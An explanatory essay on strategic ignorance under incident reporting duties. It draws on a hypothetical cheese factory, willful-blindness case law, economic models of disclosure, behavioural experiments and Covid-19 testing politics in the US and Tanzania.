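# Not looking so as not to report: strategic ignorance and incident reporting duties

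## How a duty to report can reward not looking

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. Hospitals, banks, airlines, food manufacturers, carmakers, water companies and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence have such duties. Regulators rely on these reports because the people who run a plant or make a product usually learn of trouble long before outsiders do. An authority that gathers reports from many operators can also spot patterns that no single operator would see.

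Most of these duties depend on what the operator knows. Nobody can report an event they have never heard of, so the time limit for reporting normally starts when the operator learns of the event or comes to suspect it. But a report may bring a recall, an inspection, a fine, lawsuits and bad press. An operator that wants to avoid these consequences would break the law by hiding what it knows, but often would not by taking care never to find out.

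### Strategic ignorance, concealment and lack of means

Strategic ignorance is choosing not to acquire information because having it would create a duty or a disadvantage. "Looking" here covers any act that could reveal a reportable event, such as testing a product, monitoring a process, reading logs or following up an odd result. The definition depends on the reason for not looking, since an operator may stay silent for other reasons.

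Suppose the law requires a cheese factory to tell the food regulator, and to recall the cheese, if it has sold a batch containing Listeria, a bacterium that can kill. If the factory tests a batch it has already shipped, finds Listeria and says nothing, it is concealing an event it knows about. If it stops testing because a positive result would force a recall, it is strategically ignorant. If it does not test because it cannot afford a laboratory, or because no laboratory within reach can do the work, it lacks the means to look. In all three cases, the regulator receives no report.

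The regulator's response should depend on why a factory reports nothing. A free testing service helps a factory that cannot afford a laboratory, but not one that avoids testing for fear of what it would find. Fines for hiding results may deter concealment, but they don't apply to a factory that has stopped testing and so has no results to hide.

One practical test for telling the cases apart is whether the operator would look if a bad result carried no consequences. If it would, the ignorance is strategic. In real companies motives are mixed, and a manager who cuts the testing budget may not know how much of the decision was about saving money. Investigators then have to rely on circumstantial evidence: how cheap the test was, whether the company kept paying for tests that could only bring good news, and whether the cut came shortly after a worrying result.

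### Where an operator can stop

Several things have to happen before anyone reports an event. First, something has to sense it, such as a swab that picks up the bacteria on the factory's conveyor. Someone then has to notice the signal, which may mean opening the laboratory's email and seeing one positive line among two hundred negative ones. Staff then investigate, taking more samples and working out which batches passed over the dirty conveyor. Finally, a manager or a lawyer classifies the event by deciding whether the facts amount to contamination under the statute.

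An operator that wants to avoid reporting has an option at every stage. It can take no swabs. It can take swabs and leave the results unread, or set an alarm threshold too high for any result to trigger. It can clean the conveyor without ordering a second test, so that nobody establishes which batches went out. It can leave the facts unclassified by never showing them to the person with authority to classify them. Or it can complete all of these steps and still not report.

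The earlier an operator stops in the process that leads to a report, the less evidence it leaves. If it classifies an incident and then stays silent, it is plainly concealing it, and there will be a file that a whistleblower or a court can find. If it leaves test results unread, there is still a file, but the operator can dispute who knew what. An operator that never took a swab has no results that could leak and no employee troubled by them, and it can truthfully tell the regulator that it knew of no contamination.

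Classification is the hardest stage to place because it can involve either concealment or not looking. A manager who has all the facts about an event but doesn't classify it is effectively concealing it, whereas avoiding a request for the facts needed to classify it is a way of not looking.

### What starts the duty

The reporting trigger is the fact or state of mind that starts the legal duty. Under an actual-knowledge trigger, the duty starts when someone at the company knows the event happened. Under a suspicion trigger, it starts earlier, when someone suspects the event happened. Under a constructive-knowledge trigger, the law treats the company as knowing what it would have learned through reasonable diligence, a standard lawyers usually shorten to "should have known". Under a formal-determination trigger, the duty starts only when the company, or a designated body inside it, decides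 that the event meets the legal definition.

The choice can move the start of the duty by weeks. Suppose that on 1 April a shop tells the cheese factory that two customers have fallen ill. A careful factory would test its stock at once and have a result by 5 April. This one waits for its routine swab, and the quality manager becomes worried when it comes back positive on 9 April. A laboratory confirms Listeria in a shipped batch on 14 April. The factory's safety committee meets on 2 May and declares the batch contaminated.

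| Trigger | Duty begins | How the factory could put it off |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive knowledge | 5 April | It cannot by staying ignorant, but it can dispute what diligence required |
| Suspicion | 9 April | Take no swab, or leave the result unread |
| Actual knowledge | 14 April | Order no confirming test |
| Formal determination | 2 May | Hold no committee meeting |

A duty triggered by a formal determination gives the operator the most control, because the operator chooses when to make the determination, but the regulator gets considered reports and few false alarms. A duty triggered by suspicion produces earlier and more numerous reports, and staff who fear a penalty for missing something may report everything. Such a duty also gives a nervous operator a reason to avoid the weak early signals that raise suspicion.

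Only constructive knowledge covers an operator that never looked, because it does not depend on what anyone in the company actually thought. It also covers an operator that was merely careless and never thought of the danger. But it is hard to prove, because someone has to establish, perhaps years later, what a diligent operator would have done and found. In a young industry with no agreed tests, that can be largely a matter of opinion. Legislators can settle this in advance by writing the tests into the law, as some have.

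### Willful blindness

Criminal courts dealt with a version of this problem long ago. A courier who takes care never to open a suitcase does not, strictly speaking, know that it holds drugs, but the legal doctrine of willful blindness treats deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it.

The leading American statement on deliberate ignorance comes from a patent dispute about deep fryers. The law firm Perkins Coie recounts the facts in its note *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* SEB, a French maker of home appliances, invented a fryer whose outer surfaces stay cool. In 1997 its competitor Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, to supply fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer to check for conflicting patents, without telling him that it had copied SEB's design, and he missed SEB's patent.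 When SEB sued, Pentalpha argued that it had not known of the patent either.

In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled against Pentalpha. The Court found that the federal appeals courts agree on two requirements for willful blindness. The defendant must personally believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The lower court had used a looser standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk. According to a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, the Court objected that this standard did not require "active efforts" to avoid knowing.

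In 1990, the federal appeals court in Chicago had considered what counts as an effort to avoid the truth in *United States v. Giovanetti*. A man named Janis had rented a house to an acquaintance who used it for illegal gambling, and prosecutors charged Janis with helping. The trial judge gave the jury an "ostrich instruction", which allowed jurors to infer knowledge from suspicion combined with indifference to the truth. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the appeals court, held that the instruction did not fit the case. The house was just off the road Janis took to work, and he could easily have driven by to check. He never did, but failing to check is different from acting to avoid the truth. Posner thought the case would have been different if the house had been on Janis's usual route and Janis had changed his route to avoid seeing it. Without a distinction like this, juries could convict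 people for negligence under statutes that require knowledge.

A company that never set up a test is in much the same position as Janis. It has failed to check, and it can usually offer an innocent explanation, such as cost, other priorities, or the fact that no competitor tests either. The requirement of belief is also hard to meet, because before any test a sensible manager might put the chance of a problem at one in twenty, which is not a high probability. In a large company, the engineer who suspects a problem and the executive who refuses to fund the test may also be different people, so a prosecutor may struggle to find one person who both held the belief and chose not to test.

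A company that cancels a working test in the week after a bad result is far more exposed to liability, because cancelling is an act and the result gave the company reason to believe there was a problem. The doctrine therefore has some force against operators that stop looking after they receive a signal, but little against those that arranged from the start to receive none.

### When looking pays

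The incentive can be put as a comparison of expected costs. Assume for the moment that the operator will report any problem it finds, and let:

- *p* be the chance that there is a problem
- *c* be the cost of looking
- *R* be the cost that follows once the problem comes to light, such as a recall, fines, lawsuits and lost sales
- *D* be the private loss that early discovery avoids, such as spoiled stock or a bigger accident later on
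- *q* be the chance of outside detection, meaning that someone else discovers the problem if the operator does not look
- *F* be the penalty for not having looked.

An operator that looks pays *c* for certain and *R* if there is a problem, so its expected cost is *c* + *pR*. An operator that does not look suffers *D* if there is a problem, and with chance *q* it pays *R* and *F* as well. Its expected cost is *p*[*D* + *q*(*R* + *F*)]. Dividing both by *p*, the operator gains by looking when

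*c*/*p* + *R* < *D* + *q*(*R* + *F*)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there is a 5% chance of a problem and the test for it costs $10,000. A known problem costs the operator $2 million, late discovery adds a private loss of $0.5 million, and the chance of outside detection is 10%. There is no penalty for not having looked. Looking then costs $10,000 plus 5% of $2 million, or $110,000 on average. Not looking costs 5% of $0.7 million (the $0.5 million loss plus 10% of $2 million), or $35,000 on average, so an operator that cares only about money does not look.

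| Change to the starting figures | Expected cost of looking | Expected cost of not looking |
|---|---|---|
| None | $110,000 | $35,000 |
| The test is free | $100,000 | $35,000 |
| A known problem costs nothing (*R* = 0) | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Chance of a problem is 50% | $1,010,000 | $350,000 |
| Outside detection is 85% | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Penalty for not looking is $15 million | $110,000 | $110,000 |
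| Outside detection is 50% and the penalty is $1.4 million | $110,000 | $110,000 |

Making the test free barely narrows the gap, so this operator is not avoiding the test for lack of money. If knowing about a problem cost nothing, the operator would look in its own interest, to save the half million. This is the distinguishing feature of strategic ignorance as defined above.

The row with a 50% chance of a problem is the most troubling, because the operator's stronger suspicion gives more reason not to look. The advantage of not looking grows from $75,000 to $660,000, since a likelier problem means a likelier bill. Once *R* exceeds the right-hand side of the inequality, looking is not worthwhile, however strongly the operator suspects a problem.

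The last rows compare the tools a regulator has. With outside detection at 10%, the penalty for not having looked must reach $15 million before the operator is indifferent between looking and not looking. This is more than seven times the cost of the problem, and a small company could never pay it. If the chance of outside detection rises to 50%, a $1.4 million penalty is enough. Better detection raises the odds of paying *R* as well as *F*. At 85%, the regulator needs no special penalty.

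The rule assumes that the operator is risk-neutral and that people can estimate *q*. An executive who expects to leave the company before anyone outside finds the problem may put *q* even lower. The rule also leaves out harm to other people. Customers' illness counts only to the extent that courts, regulators or the market make it a cost to the factory. Where they don't, an operator can judge its own interest correctly while the public suffers serious harm.

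### Why a heavier penalty for concealment is not enough

Legislators who want more reports often rely on penalties for concealment. To show the effect of such a penalty, we no longer assume that the operator always reports. It can keep a discovery to itself, but it faces an extra penalty *G* if an outsider finds the problem and shows that the operator knew. All other figures stay as they were at the start, including the 10% chance of outside detection.

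With *G* at zero, the operator's cheapest option is to look and quietly repair any fault it finds. That costs $20,000 ($10,000 for the test plus 5% of 10% of $2 million), against $35,000 for not looking. Raising *G* to $3 million brings the cost of looking and hiding up to $35,000 too. Above $3 million the operator stops looking, which ends the quiet repairs as well as the concealment. It doesn't start reporting, because looking and then reporting still costs $110,000.

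For an operator that already has the bad news, reporting becomes cheaper than staying silent once the penalty *G* passes $18 million, so the penalty works as legislators intended. But an operator that never looked never pays *G*, so raising it cannot make looking more attractive.

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find a similar trade-off in a formal model. Their main application is a drug company that runs clinical trials and may suppress bad results. The firm pays for a test that can come out positive, negative or inconclusive. If it hides a negative result, an agency catches it with some probability and fines it. Stricter enforcement leads the firm to hide fewer results, but also to run fewer tests, including some whose results it would have reported honestly.

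Part of the reason is the expected fine. The other part is that when an active agency has searched a silent firm and found nothing, the public grows more confident that the firm has nothing to hide, which makes both staying silent and never testing more profitable. Dahm and his co-authors show that a higher chance of detection can therefore leave society worse off, even if the extra monitoring costs nothing. In their model, however, the agency looks for hidden test results and cannot punish a firm for having none. The *q* in the decision rule above is the chance that someone finds the problem itself, so raising it has the opposite effect.

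In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) models a seller who may withhold an estimate of an asset's value. Surprisingly, the seller discloses less often as the damages for withholding or the chance of getting caught increases. These results come from models, and how strong the effects are in a given industry is an empirical question.

### The paradox of compulsory disclosure

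The economic theory behind this is older. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded that a seller can be expected to test its product and tell buyers the results if disclosure is voluntary, and that only a rule making disclosure compulsory can lead it to do neither.

In an invented example, a product is equally likely to be worth $100, $60 or $20 to buyers, and the seller does not know which at first. Testing is free, and buyers cannot see whether the seller has tested. The seller can prove a test result but cannot forge one.

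Suppose disclosure is voluntary and a product is equally likely to be worth $100, $60 or $20. If buyers offer the average, $60, when a seller says nothing about its product, the seller gains by testing in secret and showing the result only if it is $100. Buyers can work this out, so they infer that a silent seller's product is worth $60 or $20, and they offer $40. A seller with a $60 product then gains by proving its value. That leaves only sellers with $20 products silent, so buyers lower their offer to $20. A seller that has not tested also gets $20, because buyers cannot tell it from one that is hiding a bad result, so it does better to test. In the end every seller tests and buyers learn what every product is worth, a process that economists call unraveling.

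Now suppose the seller must publish any result it has, and the state can enforce this rule. The rule makes "we have not tested" believable, because a seller that had tested would have to publish the result. Buyers therefore pay a silent seller the average, $60. A seller that tests receives $100, $60 or $20 with equal probability, which also averages $60. It gains nothing by testing, so even a small cost or a slight dislike of risk is enough to deter it.

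The result depends on several assumptions. Buyers must read silence as bad news under the voluntary rule, and they must be unable to see the test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that if the market could see which test a seller had chosen, even when the seller published nothing, the seller would have no reason to prefer one test to another and would skip any test that cost money. Testing is attractive because the seller can hide a failed test. The three also point out that unraveling is only partial when a seller might have no result for honest reasons, since sellers with bad results can then pass for uninformed ones.

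The half of the argument about compulsory disclosure depends on enforcement. If the state could not tell whether a firm had tested, a firm with a bad result would deny having one, and disclosure would be voluntary in practice. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, explicitly assume that the state can tell, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. Testing is also free in Matthews and Postlewaite's model, and sellers must not profit on average from having informed buyers. The law must also let the seller choose whether to test.

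Only part of this carries over to incident reporting. The argument about compulsory disclosure fits well enough, because where the law requires companies to report known incidents, a company with no reports looks like one with no incidents. The argument about voluntary disclosure fits badly. Unraveling needs an audience that assumes the worst of anyone who stays silent, and the public seldom assumes that a factory is poisoning people because it has issued no statement. A clean test result also earns an operator less than it earns a seller, since few customers pay extra for cheese because a test found no Listeria. Repealing a reporting duty would therefore be unlikely to lead to much more testing or disclosure. The better lesson is that a duty to disclose leaves a gap unless it comes with a duty to test. Matthews and Postlewaite ended their paper by discussing whether testing should be compulsory.

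### Is less testing a bad thing?

The argument so far assumes that society wants operators to look. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) complicates this assumption by distinguishing information that only predicts what a thing is worth from information that allows somebody to make it worth more. A seller who is allowed to withhold bad news has a reason to investigate even when nobody can put the answer to use, because good news raises the price. In Shavell's model, voluntary disclosure therefore leads to too much investigation, and compulsory disclosure by sellers is the better rule. On this view, some of the testing that a disclosure duty discourages would have been wasteful.

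The defence works less well for incidents, where information usually does have a use. Someone can recall the cheese. Polinsky and Shavell's later model is closer to that situation. Each firm can learn the expected harm from its product, *h*, at a cost that varies from firm to firm, and buyers who learn of a high *h* can decline to buy. Write π(*h*) for the firm's profit when buyers expect harm *h*, and E for an average over the possible values. Under compulsory disclosure, testing is worth

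E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

to the firm, the average profit when buyers know the truth minus the profit when they assume the average. Polinsky and Shavell show that this is positive, because a firm that knows the risk can adjust its price to it. So firms whose tests are cheap enough do test under a compulsory rule, and the stark conclusion of 1985 softens into a matter of degree.

Testing is still worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary. The firm can hide bad results, and if it doesn't test, it does worse than it would under compulsory disclosure because buyers suspect it of hiding something. More firms therefore test under the voluntary rule, and more good news comes out, but bad news stays hidden. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the extra testing outweighs the hidden bad news. They expect firms to test too little under compulsory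 disclosure, since a firm captures only part of what the information is worth to its customers. With a straight-line demand curve, the firm's gain from testing is exactly half of society's.

The effect of a duty to disclose depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care. Firms therefore take the required care and avoid paying, so the earlier results still hold. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Buyers then expect compensation and don't need to know the risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. In the decision rule, strict liability adds to *D* because the firm bears the cost of harm it did not look for, and finding the fault early saves it money. The model assumes that every victim gets paid. If victims cannot trace their injury to its source, the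 firm has much less reason to look.

Polinsky and Shavell also say that a regulator with perfect information would control the testing directly and require firms to disclose the results. Real regulators do this only partially. For instance, American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but need not test them for heavier riders.

All the models so far assume that the firm has no idea what a test will show. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop that assumption, and their example is closer to most incident cases. A woman who has lived in her house for ten years suspects that there is water under the foundations. She could hire a surveyor to find out. If the survey found water, an owner could fix the damage and prevent more, so the information is worth having. But she plans to sell, and the law would require her to show the buyer the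 report.

Bar-Gill and Porat find that the wrong owners investigate under that duty. Owners whose houses are probably sound hire surveyors to prove it, although the survey serves no other purpose. Owners with good reason to suspect water hire nobody and sell at the price of an average unsurveyed house. In the cheese factory calculation, too, the advantage of not looking grew as suspicion grew.

In the simplest version of the model, voluntary disclosure does worse than compulsory disclosure, because a seller who finds water keeps quiet and the buyer never makes the repair. Bar-Gill and Porat also examine a rule that requires the seller to reveal what she knows, but only after the contract is signed. She then has more reason to investigate than under ordinary compulsory disclosure, and the buyer still learns about the water in time to deal with it. A real objection is that this is unfair to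 the buyer, who pays for the house before hearing the news. Whether a party looks at all therefore depends partly on when it must disclose and how much disclosure at that point would hurt it, which matters for the design of reporting rules.

### How individuals behave

The theory assumes that operators decide whether to look by calculating what they stand to gain or lose, but experiments on individuals suggest that people avoid awkward information even when no law applies and very little money is at stake.

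In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, an experiment that many others have copied. Each participant chose between two ways of paying themselves and an anonymous partner. In the basic version, option A gave the chooser $6 and the partner $1, while option B gave each of them $5. Of the 19 choosers, 74% took the fair option, B.

In a second version, the choosers still saw that A would bring them $6 and B $5, but they did not see their partner's payments. These were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, so that A gave the partner $5 and B gave $1. Choosers could find out which by clicking a button, free of charge. Of 32 choosers, 44% did not click. In half of the pairs the payments were the same as in the basic version, and only 38% of the choosers in those pairs took the fair option. Many people who would have shared if they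 had seen the consequences took the extra dollar because they could avoid looking.

These percentages are rough because the groups were small. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled the experiments that followed, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and 56 treatment effects. On average, 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. Having the option to stay ignorant lowered altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points.

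The experiments add a motive that the decision rule leaves out. A quality manager who would gain nothing from a cover-up may still prefer not to open the laboratory's email, because reading it would oblige her either to act or to think worse of herself. However, none of the participants faced a regulator, and an experiment over a few dollars cannot show how a board of directors will act when it faces a possible recall. In *Combatting Willful Ignorance*, an essay for general readers, Linh Vu, the lead author of the meta-analysis, suggests that making the ethical choice the default may work better than heavy moral pressure, which threatens people's self-image and may push them towards not knowing. She adds that researchers have yet to test the idea systematically.

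## Covid-19: limiting tests to limit case counts

Governments can face the same choice as the cheese factory. During the Covid-19 pandemic, most people followed the number of confirmed cases, which includes only infections detected by a test. A government that limits testing can therefore lower the number without hiding any results. It may want to do this because bad news about an epidemic loses votes and reduces trade and tourism. For example, other countries banned travellers from southern Africa after South Africa reported the Omicron variant in 2021. States must report some outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), but their own voters also saw the daily case count.

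### What a case count measures

Suppose 2,000 of a town's 100,000 people have the virus. If the town has only 1,000 tests, it tests only people with clear symptoms and finds 200 cases. If it has 5,000 tests, it can also test people who feel well but have been near a patient, and it finds 500 cases. Positivity is the share of tests that come back positive.

| Testing policy | Infected people | Tests | Confirmed cases | Positivity |
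|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Symptoms and contacts | 2,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |

The outbreak is the same in both rows, but the count is 60% lower in the first. Confirmed cases equal tests multiplied by positivity, so a rising count can come from more tests, more infection or both. If more testing is the only cause, positivity should fall, because the extra tests go to people who are less likely to have the virus. If positivity rises while testing expands, the virus is almost certainly spreading.

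Positivity is hard to interpret without the number of tests. If infections in the town doubled to 4,000 and it still did 5,000 tests, it would find about 1,000 cases, and positivity would again be 20%. HeraldNet's *More testing isn't driving increase in Covid cases*, a commentary from June 2020, therefore advised readers to look at the two figures together.

Testing can also slow the outbreak, since people who know they are infected can stay at home. In a message quoted by CNN (2020), the medical correspondent Sanjay Gupta pointed out that enough testing should eventually bring cases down. In the decision rule above, this reduction is part of *D*, the loss that early discovery avoids. But testing adds cases to the count at once, and the benefit arrives weeks later.

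### President Trump's remarks in June 2020

On 15 June 2020, at a White House meeting about elderly Americans, President Donald Trump said the downside of good testing was the number of cases it found. "If you don't test, you don't have any cases," he said, according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Trump in Roundtable Discussion on Fighting for America's Seniors*. Without tests, infections would still occur but would not be confirmed as cases.

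Five days later Trump told a rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that he had asked his officials to slow testing down, WHYY's *Trump suggests U.S. slow virus testing to avoid bad statistics* (2020) reports. On 22 June his press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, told reporters that he had made the comment "in jest" and denied that anyone had curtailed testing, according to Good Morning America (2020). When a reporter asked Trump that day whether he had given such an order, he did not answer directly, replying, "We've done too good a job," according to The Hill's *Trump denies he slowed down coronavirus testing* (2020). The next day he denied that he had been joking, saying "I don't kid", CBS News' *Trump says he wasn't joking about testing slowdown* reports.

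Trump also tweeted on 23 June that cases were up only because of the amount of testing. *Donald Trump wrong that greater testing is driving coronavirus case load* (Jacobson, 2020) compares this claim with positivity, the share of tests that were positive. From early April to early June, testing grew while positivity held steady or fell, which was consistent with the claim. After early June, testing kept reaching new highs, but positivity rose by a percentage point. Admiral Brett Giroir, who ran the federal testing effort, told Congress that positivity was going up, and CNN reports that he acknowledged a real increase in cases.

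*Trump said Covid-19 testing 'creates more cases.' We did the math* (2020), a state-by-state analysis by the health news site STAT, found that in 26 states that tested more in July than in May, cases had risen because the virus was more common. One modeller told STAT that Florida's cases had grown sevenfold in a month while its tests had only doubled.

A post on a Temple University website, *Covid testing data* (2020), objected that the same calculation gives a different answer for the country as a whole. National positivity was 7.4% in mid-May and 7.6% in mid-July, while the share of the population testing positive more than doubled. By this calculation, more testing would explain nearly all of the increase. But comparing only two dates hides the fall in positivity before June and the rise after it. Steady positivity can also occur during a growing outbreak, since testing additional, healthier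 people should have lowered the rate. The national average also combined states with very different epidemics. In late July positivity was 1.09% in New York and above 20% in Mississippi and Arizona, according to The Conversation's *Test positivity rate*.

### The August advice on people without symptoms

Until 24 August 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a test for every close contact of an infected person. It then said that people without symptoms who had spent at least 15 minutes within six feet of an infected person did "not necessarily need a test" (Healio, *CDC relaxes COVID-19 testing guidelines for asymptomatic people*, 2020), unless they were vulnerable or their doctor or local health officials recommended one. People without symptoms can spread the virus, and without a test nobody is likely to notice that they have it.

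*The Atlas Dogma* (2022), a staff report from the House of Representatives' Democratic-led Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, gives the fullest account of how the advice changed. It draws on internal emails and interviews with Trump's own appointees. The main advocate of the change was Scott Atlas, a radiologist who joined the White House as an adviser in July. In a memorandum of 3 August, he called mass testing harmful, partly because many positive results did not require any action. Another memorandum, undated, includes the complaint that widespread testing "sets up an unattainable goal that is harming this president".

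Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, told the Select Subcommittee that "significant people" in the administration wanted less testing of people who had been exposed. He disagreed but gave way. He added the clause about doctors' recommendations because he thought no doctor would tell an exposed patient to skip the test. At first he believed he had outmanoeuvred Atlas, but within two days of publication he learned that people were not reading the advice that way.

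The draft that Giroir submitted also told contacts to isolate for 14 days. The published version left this out, and Giroir told the committee that he did not know who had removed it. Saving scarce tests for the sick would not explain the omission, since untested contacts most needed to stay at home. Dropping both the test and the isolation advice fits better with a wish to avoid the consequences of a positive result.

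Two later messages suggest the same. On 27 August Paul Alexander, an adviser at the health department, circulated notes for an article defending the change, and acknowledged in them that the change "should lead to even fewer cases". On 16 September Atlas wrote to senior White House officials that more testing was "destructive to opening", because people who tested positive had to quarantine. He also made a proposal that, as the committee read it, would have made the standard laboratory test less sensitive. That would be like the factory setting an alarm threshold too high.

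The CDC reversed the change on 18 September. Its new advice to close contacts was "You need a test," as Healio's *'You need a test'* (2020) reports. In a notice to laboratories, *New Clarification on Guidelines for Testing for SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19)* (2020), the CDC explained the reversal by citing the importance of transmission by people without symptoms. It also restored the isolation advice.

The committee's report is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but its evidence allows a more charitable reading of Atlas. He may have believed that infections in low-risk people did little harm and that quarantines and closures did a great deal. Even then, he objected to the consequences of a positive result, not to the price of the test. Avoiding tests for that reason is strategic ignorance as defined above, whether the motive is public welfare or an election.

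### Did American testing fall?

Testing did not fall after the June remarks. It nearly doubled by July, then slipped in August.

| Date in 2020 | Reported tests a day | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Under 20,000 | Very few tests available |
| June | Over 400,000 | Trump's remarks |
| July | Nearly 750,000 on average | |
| August | 706,000 to 733,000 on average | CDC relaxes its advice on 24 August |
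| 1 September | 698,161 | |
| 30 September | 715,182 | CDC had restored its advice on 18 September |

The first two figures come from HeraldNet. The July average and the higher August one, which covers only part of the month, come from the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Group notes drop in nation's testing*. The lower August average comes from SouthGATV's *Plenty of coronavirus tests are available, but they're not being used*. The September figures are for single days and come from the COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort to collect state data. The economics blog Calculated Risk republished them in *September 1 COVID-19 Test Results* (2020) and *September 30 COVID-19 Test Results* (2020).

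Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, blamed the August advice for what she described to the Select Subcommittee as a "dramatic decline" in tests at the end of August and the start of September. On 16 September she warned colleagues of a third week of significant declines. The national totals show a smaller change, and much of the decline came earlier. SouthGATV reported that commercial laboratories did about 2.8 million tests in the week ending 26 July and 2.1 million in the week ending 23 August, the day before the advice changed.

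Testing also fell for other reasons. TribLive reports that commercial laboratories with backlogs had urged doctors to focus on their highest-risk patients, and that some people had lost patience with slow results. In Iowa, testing fell by 40% in two weeks although the state had plenty of supplies.

The advice may still have reduced testing among contacts, but national totals cannot show this because they combine contacts with patients, hospital staff and everyone else. Positivity was 6.1% on 1 September and 6.2% on 30 September, so there is no sign of a large change in who was getting tested, but a comparison of only two days could easily miss a dip between them.

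To estimate the effect of politics, a study would have to compare places with similar outbreaks and test supplies but different political stakes. Comparing Republican and Democratic states is not enough, because the virus reached them at different times and their laboratory capacity differed.

### Tanzania stops publishing

Tanzania confirmed its first case on 16 March 2020. By late April it had 480 cases, 69% more than five days earlier, according to DW. Its prime minister was warning against people who spread "false statistics". The count was based on very little testing. The Institute for Security Studies' *Magufuli confronts COVID-19 with prayer and snake oil* puts the total at 652 tests, or about 12 per million inhabitants. DW gives about 500 per million for Africa as a whole. In mid-May African Business' *Tanzania risks pariah status in Covid-19 response* (2020) reported that 73% of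 the tests had been positive. The rate was high partly because Tanzania mainly tested people with the worst symptoms.

In a speech in early May, President John Magufuli said he had sent the national laboratory samples from a goat, a sheep, a bird and a papaya under human names, and that the papaya and others had tested positive, according to New Hampshire Public Radio. He accused the health ministry of "fueling panic" with its figures and ordered a criminal investigation into the tests, according to Good Governance Africa's *Tanzania*. He then dismissed the laboratory's director, Nyambura Moremi. In June he thanked God for eradicating the virus from the country, according to Global Voices' *In Tanzania, full-throttle COVID-19 denial leaves citizens without access to public health information* (2021).

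Tanzania's official figures stopped at 509 cases and 21 deaths. Reporters Without Borders' *Tanzanian media unable to cover Covid-19 epidemic* dates the last figures to 29 April, while DispatchLIVE's *Why the silence, Africa?* (2020) dates them to 8 May. An aid official told DispatchLIVE that the government did not want any information about Covid-19 in the country, though a government spokesman had earlier denied withholding any.

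Tanzania appears to have both avoided looking for cases and concealed some it found, because some testing continued after it stopped publishing figures. *Whole-genome sequencing of SARS-CoV-2 isolates from symptomatic and asymptomatic individuals in Tanzania* used samples from adults who had tested positive between January and May 2021. Of the 29 samples that were good enough to sequence, 22 contained the Beta variant and four contained Delta.

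Withholding case counts did not protect Tanzania from all the consequences of bad news. By mid-May 2020, Zambia and Kenya had closed their borders with it for fear of infection, African Business reports. Unlike the cheese factory's customers, these neighbours had good reason to assume the worst, because they had seen the count rise steeply before Tanzania stopped reporting it.

### What antibody surveys found

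A blood test for antibodies can reveal an infection months after it has passed, so researchers can estimate how far a virus spread even if nobody was testing at the time. *Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies among children and adolescents* (Lyimo, Fougeroux and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of 501 people under 20 in two villages in north-eastern Tanzania in July 2021. The researchers set the threshold for a positive result using blood collected in the same villages before the pandemic. They found antibodies to the virus in 39.7% of those tested in one village and 32.5% in the other.

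Two months later Nyawale, Moremi and colleagues (2022), in *High Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in Mwanza, Northwestern Tanzania*, surveyed households in three districts of Mwanza region. Moremi is the laboratory director whom Magufuli had dismissed. Of 805 unvaccinated people, 50.4% had antibodies, close to the 56.2% found by an earlier study in South Africa's Gauteng province. The level of infection was therefore not unusual.

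Neither survey gives a national rate, since one covered only young people in two villages and the other covered districts that the researchers had picked themselves. Even so, infections far exceeded the official count. The WHO eventually recorded about 39,000 cases in Tanzania, less than 0.1% of the population. More than half were added on a single day, 2 August 2021, after Magufuli's death, which suggests a backlog.

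Such a gap does not prove that a government avoided testing. *SARS-CoV-2 antibody seroprevalence and associated risk factors in an urban district* reports that 29.2% of people surveyed in Yaoundé, the capital of Cameroon, in late 2020 had antibodies. The national case count implied a rate of 0.09%, about 322 times lower. Most of those with antibodies had noticed no symptoms, and a country with few tests will miss nearly all such people even if its government wants to find them.

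### Excess deaths

Excess deaths are another check that does not depend on testing for the virus. Statisticians count deaths from all causes and subtract the number they would expect based on earlier years. Suppose the town in the first example normally registers 80 deaths in a month, but this month it registers 120 and attributes ten of them to Covid-19. The excess is 40, which leaves 30 deaths unexplained. If the town has also cut its testing, undetected infections are an obvious possible explanation.

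The measure has weaknesses. It includes people who died of other illnesses because hospitals were full, and it can miss some of the virus's victims when a lockdown prevents road accidents. It also needs a reliable register of deaths, so it is hard to use in countries that record few of their deaths or where a government interferes with the records. According to Prospect, Magufuli ordered the authorities to stop registering deaths as well as cases.

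### Shortage or avoidance?

Test positivity rates, antibody surveys and excess deaths can show that a case count is too low, but not why. Explaining why requires evidence of how the government behaved, particularly whether it lacked the means to test.

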